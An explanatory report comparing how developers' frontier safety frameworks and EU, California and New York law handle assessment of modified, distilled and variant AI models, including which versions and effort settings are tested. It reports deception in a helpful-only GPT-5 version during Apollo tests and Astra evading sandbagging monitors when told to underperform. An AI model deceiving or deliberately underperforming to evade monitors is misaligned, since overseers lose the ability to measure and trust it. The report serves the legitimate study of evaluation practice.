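Anthropic can also decide that it has met its threshold for automated AI research without identifying a model that crossed it. One way to meet the threshold is to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its normal rate, with automation as a plausible major cause. In Anthropic's example, if computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate of progress, two years of normal growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

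On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

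A company-wide threshold is useful for variants because it can capture their combined effect. When many models share the research work, each might remain below a threshold even though together they speed up progress dramatically. But a company-wide threshold complicates other parts of the policy that depend on individual models. For example, Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. When a decision about the threshold is based on future models, it is unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable.

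### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may continue. The officer is also responsible for judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether a new model is "significantly" more capable.

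The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members, receive the report after approval. They must approve it themselves only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small. The trust can also request an external review.

Anthropic has some checks on these decisions, most of which happen after the decisions are made. Each Risk Report must review whether earlier decisions to use in-scope models internally between reports still look reasonable. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments about risk were correct. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted report, so they could notice if an important internal model were missing.

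### Google DeepMind

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By 2025 it had dropped both figures and instead intended to test its most powerful frontier models regularly, and to evaluate any that might show an exceptional increase in capability.

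Google DeepMind calls its dangerous-capability tests early-warning evaluations. Each has an alert threshold, set low enough to warn staff that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. The safe interval between rounds therefore depends on how fast models improve. If a score of 80 corresponds to the critical level, models gain 5 points a month, and staff test every three months, the alert threshold should be no higher than 65. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, staff must lower the threshold to 50 or test every six weeks.

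This method can also cover derived models if they improve no faster than the developer expects. A routine update released between rounds would probably stay within the 15-point margin, but a model fine-tuned on the skill the test measures might gain 20 points in a week and exceed it.

The 2026 framework adds the lighter check on new versions, much like the preliminary test in version 2 of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind defines a single model by its shared foundational training run, but this definition is becoming less useful as post-training matters more. Two versions could share a pretraining run and still differ greatly in their ability to hack. The lighter check should catch that difference, so its quality matters more than the definition.

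Google's governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind gives staff considerable freedom to decide which models count as the most powerful and what "regularly" means, so the objection to Anthropic's "routinely" also applies here.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

These four companies published frameworks in 2025, and the rules below come from those texts.

Microsoft has the clearest schedule. It checks its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous capabilities during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment. It then repeats the check at least every six months, to account for improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Critics had noted that Anthropic's version 2 lacked such a deadline. Models that show frontier-level ability in the check get a deeper assessment. Because the framework covers only Microsoft's most advanced models, a small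 specialised model might never be checked under it. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision.

Amazon sets no interval between assessments. It tests new frontier models during training and before deployment, and tests deployed models again before releasing any major update that could meaningfully enhance their underlying capabilities. Staff therefore have to predict an update's effect to decide whether they must measure it, and OpenAI has the same difficulty. If a model exceeds one of Amazon's thresholds, the testers report to senior leaders, including the chief security officer.

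During development, Meta compares a model's performance with what it expects from a reference class of similar models, and unexpected results can trigger further tests. It typically repeats its evaluations when a frontier model is near or at the end of training. A leadership team decides whether to approve the release. Meta does not appear to set a fixed interval between assessments or a separate rule for distilled and fine-tuned models. This omission is notable because Meta has published the weights of many models, and outsiders regularly derive new versions from them.

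xAI sets numerical limits for the systems it deploys. For example, a system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects. This limit needs no reference model, and staff could apply it to any variant. But it measures how well the safeguards work rather than what the model could do without them. A fine-tuned model might become much more capable in biology and still meet the limit because it continues to refuse. xAI does not appear to specify which variants need a new test.

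### The rules compared

| Developer and framework | Trigger for a new assessment | Reference point | Derived models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses | The threshold; for derived models, also the parent | Ordinarily no additional safety measures if the parent is below High | Safety Advisory Group on unclear cases; leadership on release |
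| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Level at the previous test | Parent's tests allow for post-training costing under 1% of training | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–2026) | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements | Last fully assessed model | Same test as any other model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
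| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Report every three to six months; separate analysis for a significantly more capable public model or riskier internal model | All models with published risk analyses | Covered if public; similar models may share an analysis | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | Lighter check suggests that a full assessment is needed | Last fully assessed version | Same model if base capabilities come mainly from the same training run; some additional testing | Google's governance bodies |
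| Microsoft (2025) | Stages of development, then at least every six months | Signs of frontier-level ability | Six-month check covers gains from fine-tuning and tools | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates |
| Amazon (2025) | New frontier model, or major update that could meaningfully enhance capability | The model before the update | Covered as major updates; otherwise no clear rule | Senior leaders receive reports of exceeded thresholds |
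| Meta (2025) | Unexpected performance during development; end of training | Reference class of similar models | Apparently no separate rule | Leadership team |
| xAI (2025) | No clear trigger for variants | Fixed numerical limits | Apparently no separate rule | No clear rule for variants |

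## What does the law require when a model is modified?

Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have done, but three laws limit what the largest developers may leave out: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three identify the most advanced models by training computation, measured in single arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP), but they treat later changes differently. In the EU, a developer must reassess a model when the earlier argument for its safety no longer holds. In California and New York, a developer must publish a report when it has "substantially modified" a model, and largely decides for itself what that means.

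### One model under EU law

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable general models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to this class. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission can also add a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

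The Act does not define when a model becomes a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle starts with its large pretraining run, and everything the same provider develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), reads them to mean that a provider's own later training never creates a new model, however much computation it uses.

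This approach resembles Google DeepMind's definition of a model by its shared training run, but it doesn't exempt later versions from assessment. The provider must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks throughout its lifecycle, so the existing duty covers each update.

The broad definition is less helpful for older models. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies this deadline to such a model's entire lifecycle. If a provider released a model in June 2025 and has kept training it since, the updated version apparently gets the 2027 deadline too, even if it is far more capable than the original.

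### Full assessments, lighter tests and report updates

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers that follow its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers severe risks, must complete a full assessment before they first release a systemic-risk model. They identify and analyse the risks, then decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and the *Safety & Security Chapter* describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. Providers can reuse any part of the model's earlier assessments that still applies.

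Between full assessments, the provider checks for changes by running lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. It can define these points by elapsed time, training computation, stage of development, who has access, computation per answer, or the tools the model can use. If the results are worrying, the provider extends the assessment or repeats it in full. The lighter tests can't replace the full assessment before first release.

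The provider also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. In it, the provider explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". Further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer can be grounds if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. Other grounds can include a serious incident or near miss, even with a similar model, and better test methods that show the old assessment was wrong. If the provider undermined the explanation by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" to make the update.

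The rule thus measures an update against the provider's own argument, which makes it more sensitive near a threshold than OpenAI's footnote 6. In the earlier example, a parent model scores 68 on a hacking test and its fine-tuned child scores 71. If the argument in the provider's report relies on scores below 70, the child's score undermines that argument.

A provider must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk identified.

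Under the Code's glossary, the assessment has to include all the versions of a model (with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards) that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions that many people use. A small version with a hundred million users therefore belongs in the assessment even if a larger one is more capable.

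### "Similarly safe or safer"

The Code allows a provider to compare a new model with a reference model, but only for one risk at a time, so the new model can qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. Each comparison is between one version of the new model and one version of the reference model.

A suitable reference model has normally been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its report. The provider must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions in Appendix 2.2:

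- After identifying the risks, the provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
- On light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of them, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
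- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other grounds to believe the risk is materially higher.

The provider must add a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors and gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

The Code contains no presumption like the one in footnote 6, so the provider must run the benchmarks and document why the conditions are met. However, the Code's reference model can have dangerous capabilities, such as High capability in biology, if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. A derived model with the same capability but weaker refusals would then fail the third condition.

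A provider whose model qualifies does not have to arrange independent external tests before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still carry out its own assessment and justify the comparison in the report it sends to the AI Office. The exemptions therefore mostly reduce outside scrutiny. This is reasonable if the comparison is right, but few people outside the company could notice a mistake in it.

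Some reference models have never been through the full assessment, because the Code also accepts any model released before its publication as a reference. The drafters gave o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. This exception should matter less each year, because fewer new models score as low as those did.

If a provider discovers that its reference model was more dangerous than it thought, it has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Appendix 2.2 does not require the provider to withdraw the derived model during those months, but the provider may separately have to update that model's report because of the discovery. The Code does not make clear whether a model exempted from external tests as "similarly safe" can become the reference model for the next one.

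### When an outsider modifies the model

The Commission uses a different rule when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. The modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

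If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^23 FLOP has used one six-hundredth of the original computation, which is far below the threshold.

Outsiders often don't know how much computation the original model took. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. In this example, the fallback is a sixth of the ordinary criterion, so a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP for its modification would become a provider only if it could not estimate the original figure.

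A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond the threshold must notify the European Commission and take on the duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

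The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a slightly modified model as a new model if the modification, such as removing the model's refusals, significantly changed the systemic risk. The Commission also has to decide who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the developer may keep control of the weights, which would be a reason to treat the result as the developer's own model.

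### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The developer must count the operations used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification it later applies. A base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but it becomes a frontier model if the developer adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

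A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

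The legislature did not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to require a report. The law doesn't prescribe specific tests for a modified model either. The developer summarises the assessments it made under its own framework, so the summary may contain little if that framework exempts a derived model from testing.

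Under the law, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This makes existing commitments more credible, but it also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. For example, a company can clearly violate a commitment to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, but probably not a commitment to retest "as appropriate".

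The law also covers some models that are never released to the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

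### New York

New York's original law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also explicitly covered smaller models trained from these by distillation, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model as California does and no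 longer includes the distillation clause. Hochul's published objection was not specifically about distillation, so legislators may have removed the clause simply to align the two states' laws.

New York's duty to report on substantially modified models is also almost identical to California's, including the provision that lets developers explain their own criteria. New York asks developers to describe their procedures "in detail", which might discourage the vaguest wording. More importantly, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules under the Act. The department could perhaps use this authority to clarify what counts as a substantial modification.

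### OpenAI's procedure

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document's scope, unlike that of the Preparedness Framework, depends on the legal computation thresholds.

For models subject to the AI Act, OpenAI will update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Its examples of what could do this are further post-training that materially changes capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. Every six months it will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if OpenAI plans to release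 a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under Appendix 2.2.

OpenAI's commitment is looser than the Code, which calls for an updated report every six months unless an exception applies. OpenAI promises only to decide whether an update is needed. The Code's first exception also requires that the model's tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same, while OpenAI mentions only material changes in capabilities. If OpenAI gave a model a new tool, this exception would no longer apply under the Code but might still apply under OpenAI's wording.

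OpenAI's commitment to lighter tests is also weaker than the Code's. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run them when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, whereas the Code makes them part of continuous assessment. OpenAI still has to follow the Code itself if it relies on the Code to comply with the Act. The full framework, which the AI Office can read, may also be stricter than the public summary.

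The document seems to have a more serious gap under California law, because it does not appear to explain how OpenAI decides that a model has been "substantially modified". Its triggers for updating a Model Report come closest to an explanation, but OpenAI limits them to models subject to the EU Act.

### Enforcement and federal override

Providers have had duties under this part of the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a provider to recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

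The states' penalties are far smaller. California's fines go up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. New York's Attorney General will be able to seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. So far, no authority appears to have publicly penalised a developer for failing to assess or report on a modified model.

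Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump had already issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation when New York enacted its law, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. In March 2026, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* described the states as leading regulation in the absence of federal legislation, and Congress does not appear to have passed an overriding law by early December.

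### One small model under three laws

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue has a large model, T, with 1 trillion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation for training computation, 6 × weights × tokens, so T took

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

T is therefore above the threshold in all three places. The developer now trains a student, S, from scratch. S has 20 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. T generated 2 trillion of those tokens. Generating a token with T takes about a third as much computation as training T on one, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP. Generating all 2 trillion therefore adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

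In the EU, the result depends on whether S is a version of T or a separate model. The Commission adopts a broad definition because techniques such as distillation make models hard to tell apart, and this favours treating S as a version of T. But S had its own large pretraining run, and the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with such a run.

If S is a version of T, it is part of a model with systemic risk, and the developer must describe S in T's Model Report and check that the argument for T's safety also holds for S. If S scores below T on the relevant benchmarks and has equally good safeguards, it may qualify as similarly safe, which would let the developer skip external tests. The developer might also be exempt from the Code's security requirements for S, because these don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

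If S is a separate model, the developer counts its computation from zero. The count must include the computation T used to write the training tokens, provided they are not public, but not the computation used to train T. The total for S is 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25, so S is not presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer would have only the general duties, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data, unless S matched the most advanced models or the Commission designated it. The count also includes computation used to write text that the developer discards. If the developer had T write 8 trillion tokens and kept the best quarter, the total would be 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and S would be presumed to pose systemic risk even though its size was the same.

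S took about 5% of the computation that California's law requires for a frontier model, even counting the computation T used to write S's training data. S would qualify only if distilling T counted as a "material modification" of T, which would add the computation used to train T. That reading is strained, because the developer trained new weights and left T unchanged. If the developer had instead made S by cutting parts out of T and training what remained, T's computation would probably count, and S would need a transparency report.

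The result will be the same in New York from 1 January 2027. The state's original law might have covered S, but only if the cost of T's work counted towards the law's $5 million limit. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training S costs about $1.7 million, and generating T's text brings the total to $7.2 million. Neither figure matters under the amended law. S could learn most of T's skill at hacking, and the developer could still release S in both states without a transparency report.

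## Which version of a model is tested, and at what reasoning effort?

Developers often measure dangerous capabilities on a different version of a model from the one they release, because refusals can make the released version's scores misleadingly low. Because testing takes time, a developer may also start before training has finished. Scores also depend on the reasoning effort setting.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to measure everything an attacker could get out of the model it plans to deploy. Staff should therefore use a version that almost never refuses, the strongest system settings and the best harness available. They should also allow for the access outsiders will have, for instance by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to publish its weights. OpenAI treats its results as lower bounds on what the model can do, because harnesses and elicitation methods keep improving.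 It does not require staff to test the exact weights that customers will use.

### Base, helpful-only and released versions

Base models have no refusal training, which makes them useful for measuring dangerous knowledge. Testers can show a base model several questions with answers and let it continue with an answer to the next one. This can give an early warning, since the base model exists before any product does. But base models follow instructions unreliably, which hides their ability in longer tasks.

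Suppose a hacking test takes 30 commands, each in an exact format, and one malformed command ends the attempt. If the base model formats 95% of commands correctly, it can complete at most 0.95^30 ≈ 21% of its attempts, even if it chooses the right action at every step. If post-training raises that rate to 99.5% without teaching the model anything new about hacking, the limit rises to 0.995^30 ≈ 86%. A low score from a base model is therefore weak evidence that later versions will be safe.

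A helpful-only version follows instructions, so it comes closest to what an attacker would have after defeating the refusals. However, the developer has to train it separately, and that training can change more than the refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests by Apollo Research in scenarios designed to provoke deception. The reasoning version of GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, and its helpful-only version did so in 28%. Testers can use a helpful-only version to measure what a model is able to do, but it is a poor guide to how the released model tends to behave.

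The helpful-only version can also score lower on capability tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both versions of GPT-5's reasoning model on knowledge of human pathogens. The ordinary version scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, the scores were 58.3% and 46.0%. Refusals were rare or absent on these question-and-answer tests, so removing them could hardly raise the scores, and the extra training may have reduced the model's skill. The two GPT-5 versions also came from checkpoints dated 13 days apart.

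On SecureBio's longer tasks, such as designing DNA fragments, the ordinary version of GPT-5 refused every prompt, so the measurement had to come from the helpful-only version. A careful developer therefore needs to test both versions and use the higher score.

### Refusals in Astra's biology scores

A developer can also correct the released version's scores for refusals. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the tests for High capability in biology. OpenAI counts each of these refusals as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on the score Astra would have reached had it answered. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions and calculates the share of correct answers among the rest. The table applies both methods to OpenAI's four tests. The figures with refusals excluded are calculated from the two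 figures OpenAI gives for each test.

| Test | Score that indicates possible High capability | Astra's raw score | Refusals excluded | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

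The correction changes the result only for tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down. That test has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused or only partly answered 16. Counting those 16 as correct gives an adjusted score of 54 out of 60. Excluding them gives 38 out of 44, which is still above the 80% mark. Excluding them assumes that Astra would do as well on those questions as on the others, and they may be harder.

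Astra exceeds the indicative score on three of the four tests with the correction and on two without it. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as a precaution. The correction could matter more for a variant near the threshold. OpenAI lists a single score of 79.2% for GPT-6 Sol on the tacit knowledge test and does not state how it counted refusals, though it rated Sol High anyway.

### The helpful-only scores for Critical

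OpenAI also tested a new helpful-only version of Astra for the Critical threshold in biology, because it has trained its models to refuse many of the relevant requests. In one test, the model must predict how well newly studied bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry receptors from different mammals. In another, it must predict which mutations will appear next in a virus that infects bacteria as the virus evolves alongside small rings of DNA called plasmids. Both tests use unpublished laboratory results, so the model cannot recall the answers.

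For each of three tests, OpenAI's summary table reports the result from whichever version of the model came closer to the indicative Critical score. On cell entry, that was the helpful-only version, which scored 0.45 to the ordinary version's 0.42, with an indicative Critical score of 0.75. It was also the helpful-only version on virus evolution, where lower is better. That version scored 12.58 and the ordinary version 13.13, with an indicative Critical score of 9.40. On the third test, about how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version came closer, scoring 0.40 to the helpful-only version's 0.35, with an indicative Critical score of 0.60.

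Using the more worrying result is sound, and here it made no difference to the rating. The versions' cell entry scores differed by 0.03, while the gap to the Critical mark was 0.30. But the same table compares Astra with GPT-6 Sol, which apparently had only one version tested. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, because Astra had two chances to get a high score.

A helpful-only version could still hide ability by deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could evade monitors designed to detect sandbagging. The evidence comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it normally does. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should respond to sandbagging with better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

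### Which versions of Claude Anthropic tests

Anthropic also uses helpful-only versions. In July 2026, it tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. That version remained well below the ability required, and the fully trained model refused to take part. The helpful-only result is more durable because it would still hold if someone found a way around the refusals.

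In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, but based its biology assessment on Mythos 5 without safeguards. It concluded that the model could help with known types of chemical and biological weapons but did not cross the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If it had tested only Fable 5, refusals and filters would have hidden some of this ability.

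Outside evaluators without special access had to test Fable 5 because Mythos 5 was not publicly available, so they could not check Anthropic's capability results on the version that mattered most. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that prompts sent through the developer interface returned a refusal if they triggered Fable 5's safeguards. An evaluator could score the refusal as a failure, which underestimates the underlying model's ability, or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead, which produces a combined score for two models.

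Anthropic also evaluates checkpoints throughout training, according to InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's documents. Testing several makes it less likely that one unusually weak version determines the result, provided Anthropic gives enough weight to the strongest.

### Fast and reasoning versions of GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 as a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. A router sent each request to one of them based on factors such as the request's complexity and the tools it needed. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions handled their requests. OpenAI also sold gpt-5-thinking-pro, which has the same weights as gpt-5-thinking but uses extra computation for parallel lines of reasoning.

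OpenAI rated gpt-5-thinking High in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but it considered the model close to being able to and wanted to be ready for future updates. It gave the pro setting the same rating. OpenAI did not repeat its ordinary safety tests at that setting because it considered the existing results strong proxies. It did run the biology tests at the pro setting, since parallel computation can raise scores and the model was already close to the threshold. This is a sensible way to decide when results can carry over, because a small gain matters most near a threshold.

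OpenAI's treatment of its fast model, gpt-5-main, is less clear. OpenAI does not appear to give it a separate biology rating, and the written discussion of the dangerous-capability tests covers reasoning models. OpenAI describes biological safeguards that monitor all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but does not mention gpt-5-main or the smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, there. In one place it says it is treating "this launch" as High, which could include every model, but the safeguards suggest a narrower decision.

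OpenAI probably considered gpt-5-main to be below High. It presents the model as the successor to GPT-4o, an older model without long reasoning. But readers cannot tell whether OpenAI tested gpt-5-main and found it below the threshold or decided in advance that it could not plausibly reach it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI states in a single sentence that the whole GPT-5 series is below High.

It has since become riskier to assume that a model is safe without long reasoning. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics with no written reasoning and found a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and mathematics is only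 an indirect guide to a model's abilities in biology or hacking.

More direct evidence comes from ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI believes Astra's knowledge of historical flaws may have inflated this result too. Still, a low effort setting would not justify skipping the test.

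### More tokens, higher scores

A reasoning model uses tokens to think, try commands and correct its mistakes, so its score depends on how many tokens it uses. OpenAI's results on ExploitGym show how this can change which variant scores higher. The test contains 869 known software flaws, and a model succeeds only if it turns the intended flaw into an attack that runs code on the target machine.

GPT-6 Sol reached 22.1%, or about 192 flaws. The older GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3%, or about 263, but used substantially more tokens, and GPT-6 Sol was ahead at comparable token counts. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the higher maximum score on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws. It scored 79.1% against 66.3%, but the two models performed about equally at similar token counts.

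An attacker with little money would therefore get more successful attacks on ExploitGym from GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol looks more dangerous if the attacker has a larger budget, but that attacker could also run GPT-6 Sol several times. If a model has a 10% chance of exploiting a particular flaw on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. The maximum score from single attempts can understate what a cheaper or more efficient model could do with the same total number of tokens.

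OpenAI allows for this on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can figure out how a program works without its source code. OpenAI adds up the tokens from four attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

The instruction to test at the strongest settings encourages evaluators to compare maximum scores. OpenAI concluded from its automated tests that GPT-6 Sol was comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity, with no clear improvement. That conclusion is reasonable for the settings OpenAI tested, but it depends partly on how long GPT-6 Sol keeps working. GPT-6 Sol might outperform GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI later added a higher effort setting, or if a customer built a harness that kept the model working longer.

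The reasoning effort at which models are compared also affects the EU Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer". If a provider used ExploitGym for the comparison, GPT-6 Sol would score lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort but higher at equal token counts, so the provider could reach opposite conclusions from the same data. A better comparison would cover scores at every token count, and would be repeated in dollars because a token from a small tier usually costs less.

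A small model can outperform a larger one if it works for longer. For GPT-5, OpenAI tested attacks on five simulated computer networks, with 30 attempts at each. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking broke into none of them, while gpt-5-thinking-mini succeeded twice on one. With hints, the mini model became the first to complete a harder scenario involving an online shop. OpenAI said the likely reason was that the larger model typically stopped sooner. The larger model's score of zero may therefore reflect its tendency to stop early more than its knowledge of hacking.

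Some of the strongest evidence for Astra's Critical rating came from very long runs. OpenAI used its Codex harness at the "Ultra" effort setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. Human experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra took 29 hours to develop a working attack on a browser version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. If the testers had stopped the browser run after a day, they would have recorded no working attack on the browser.

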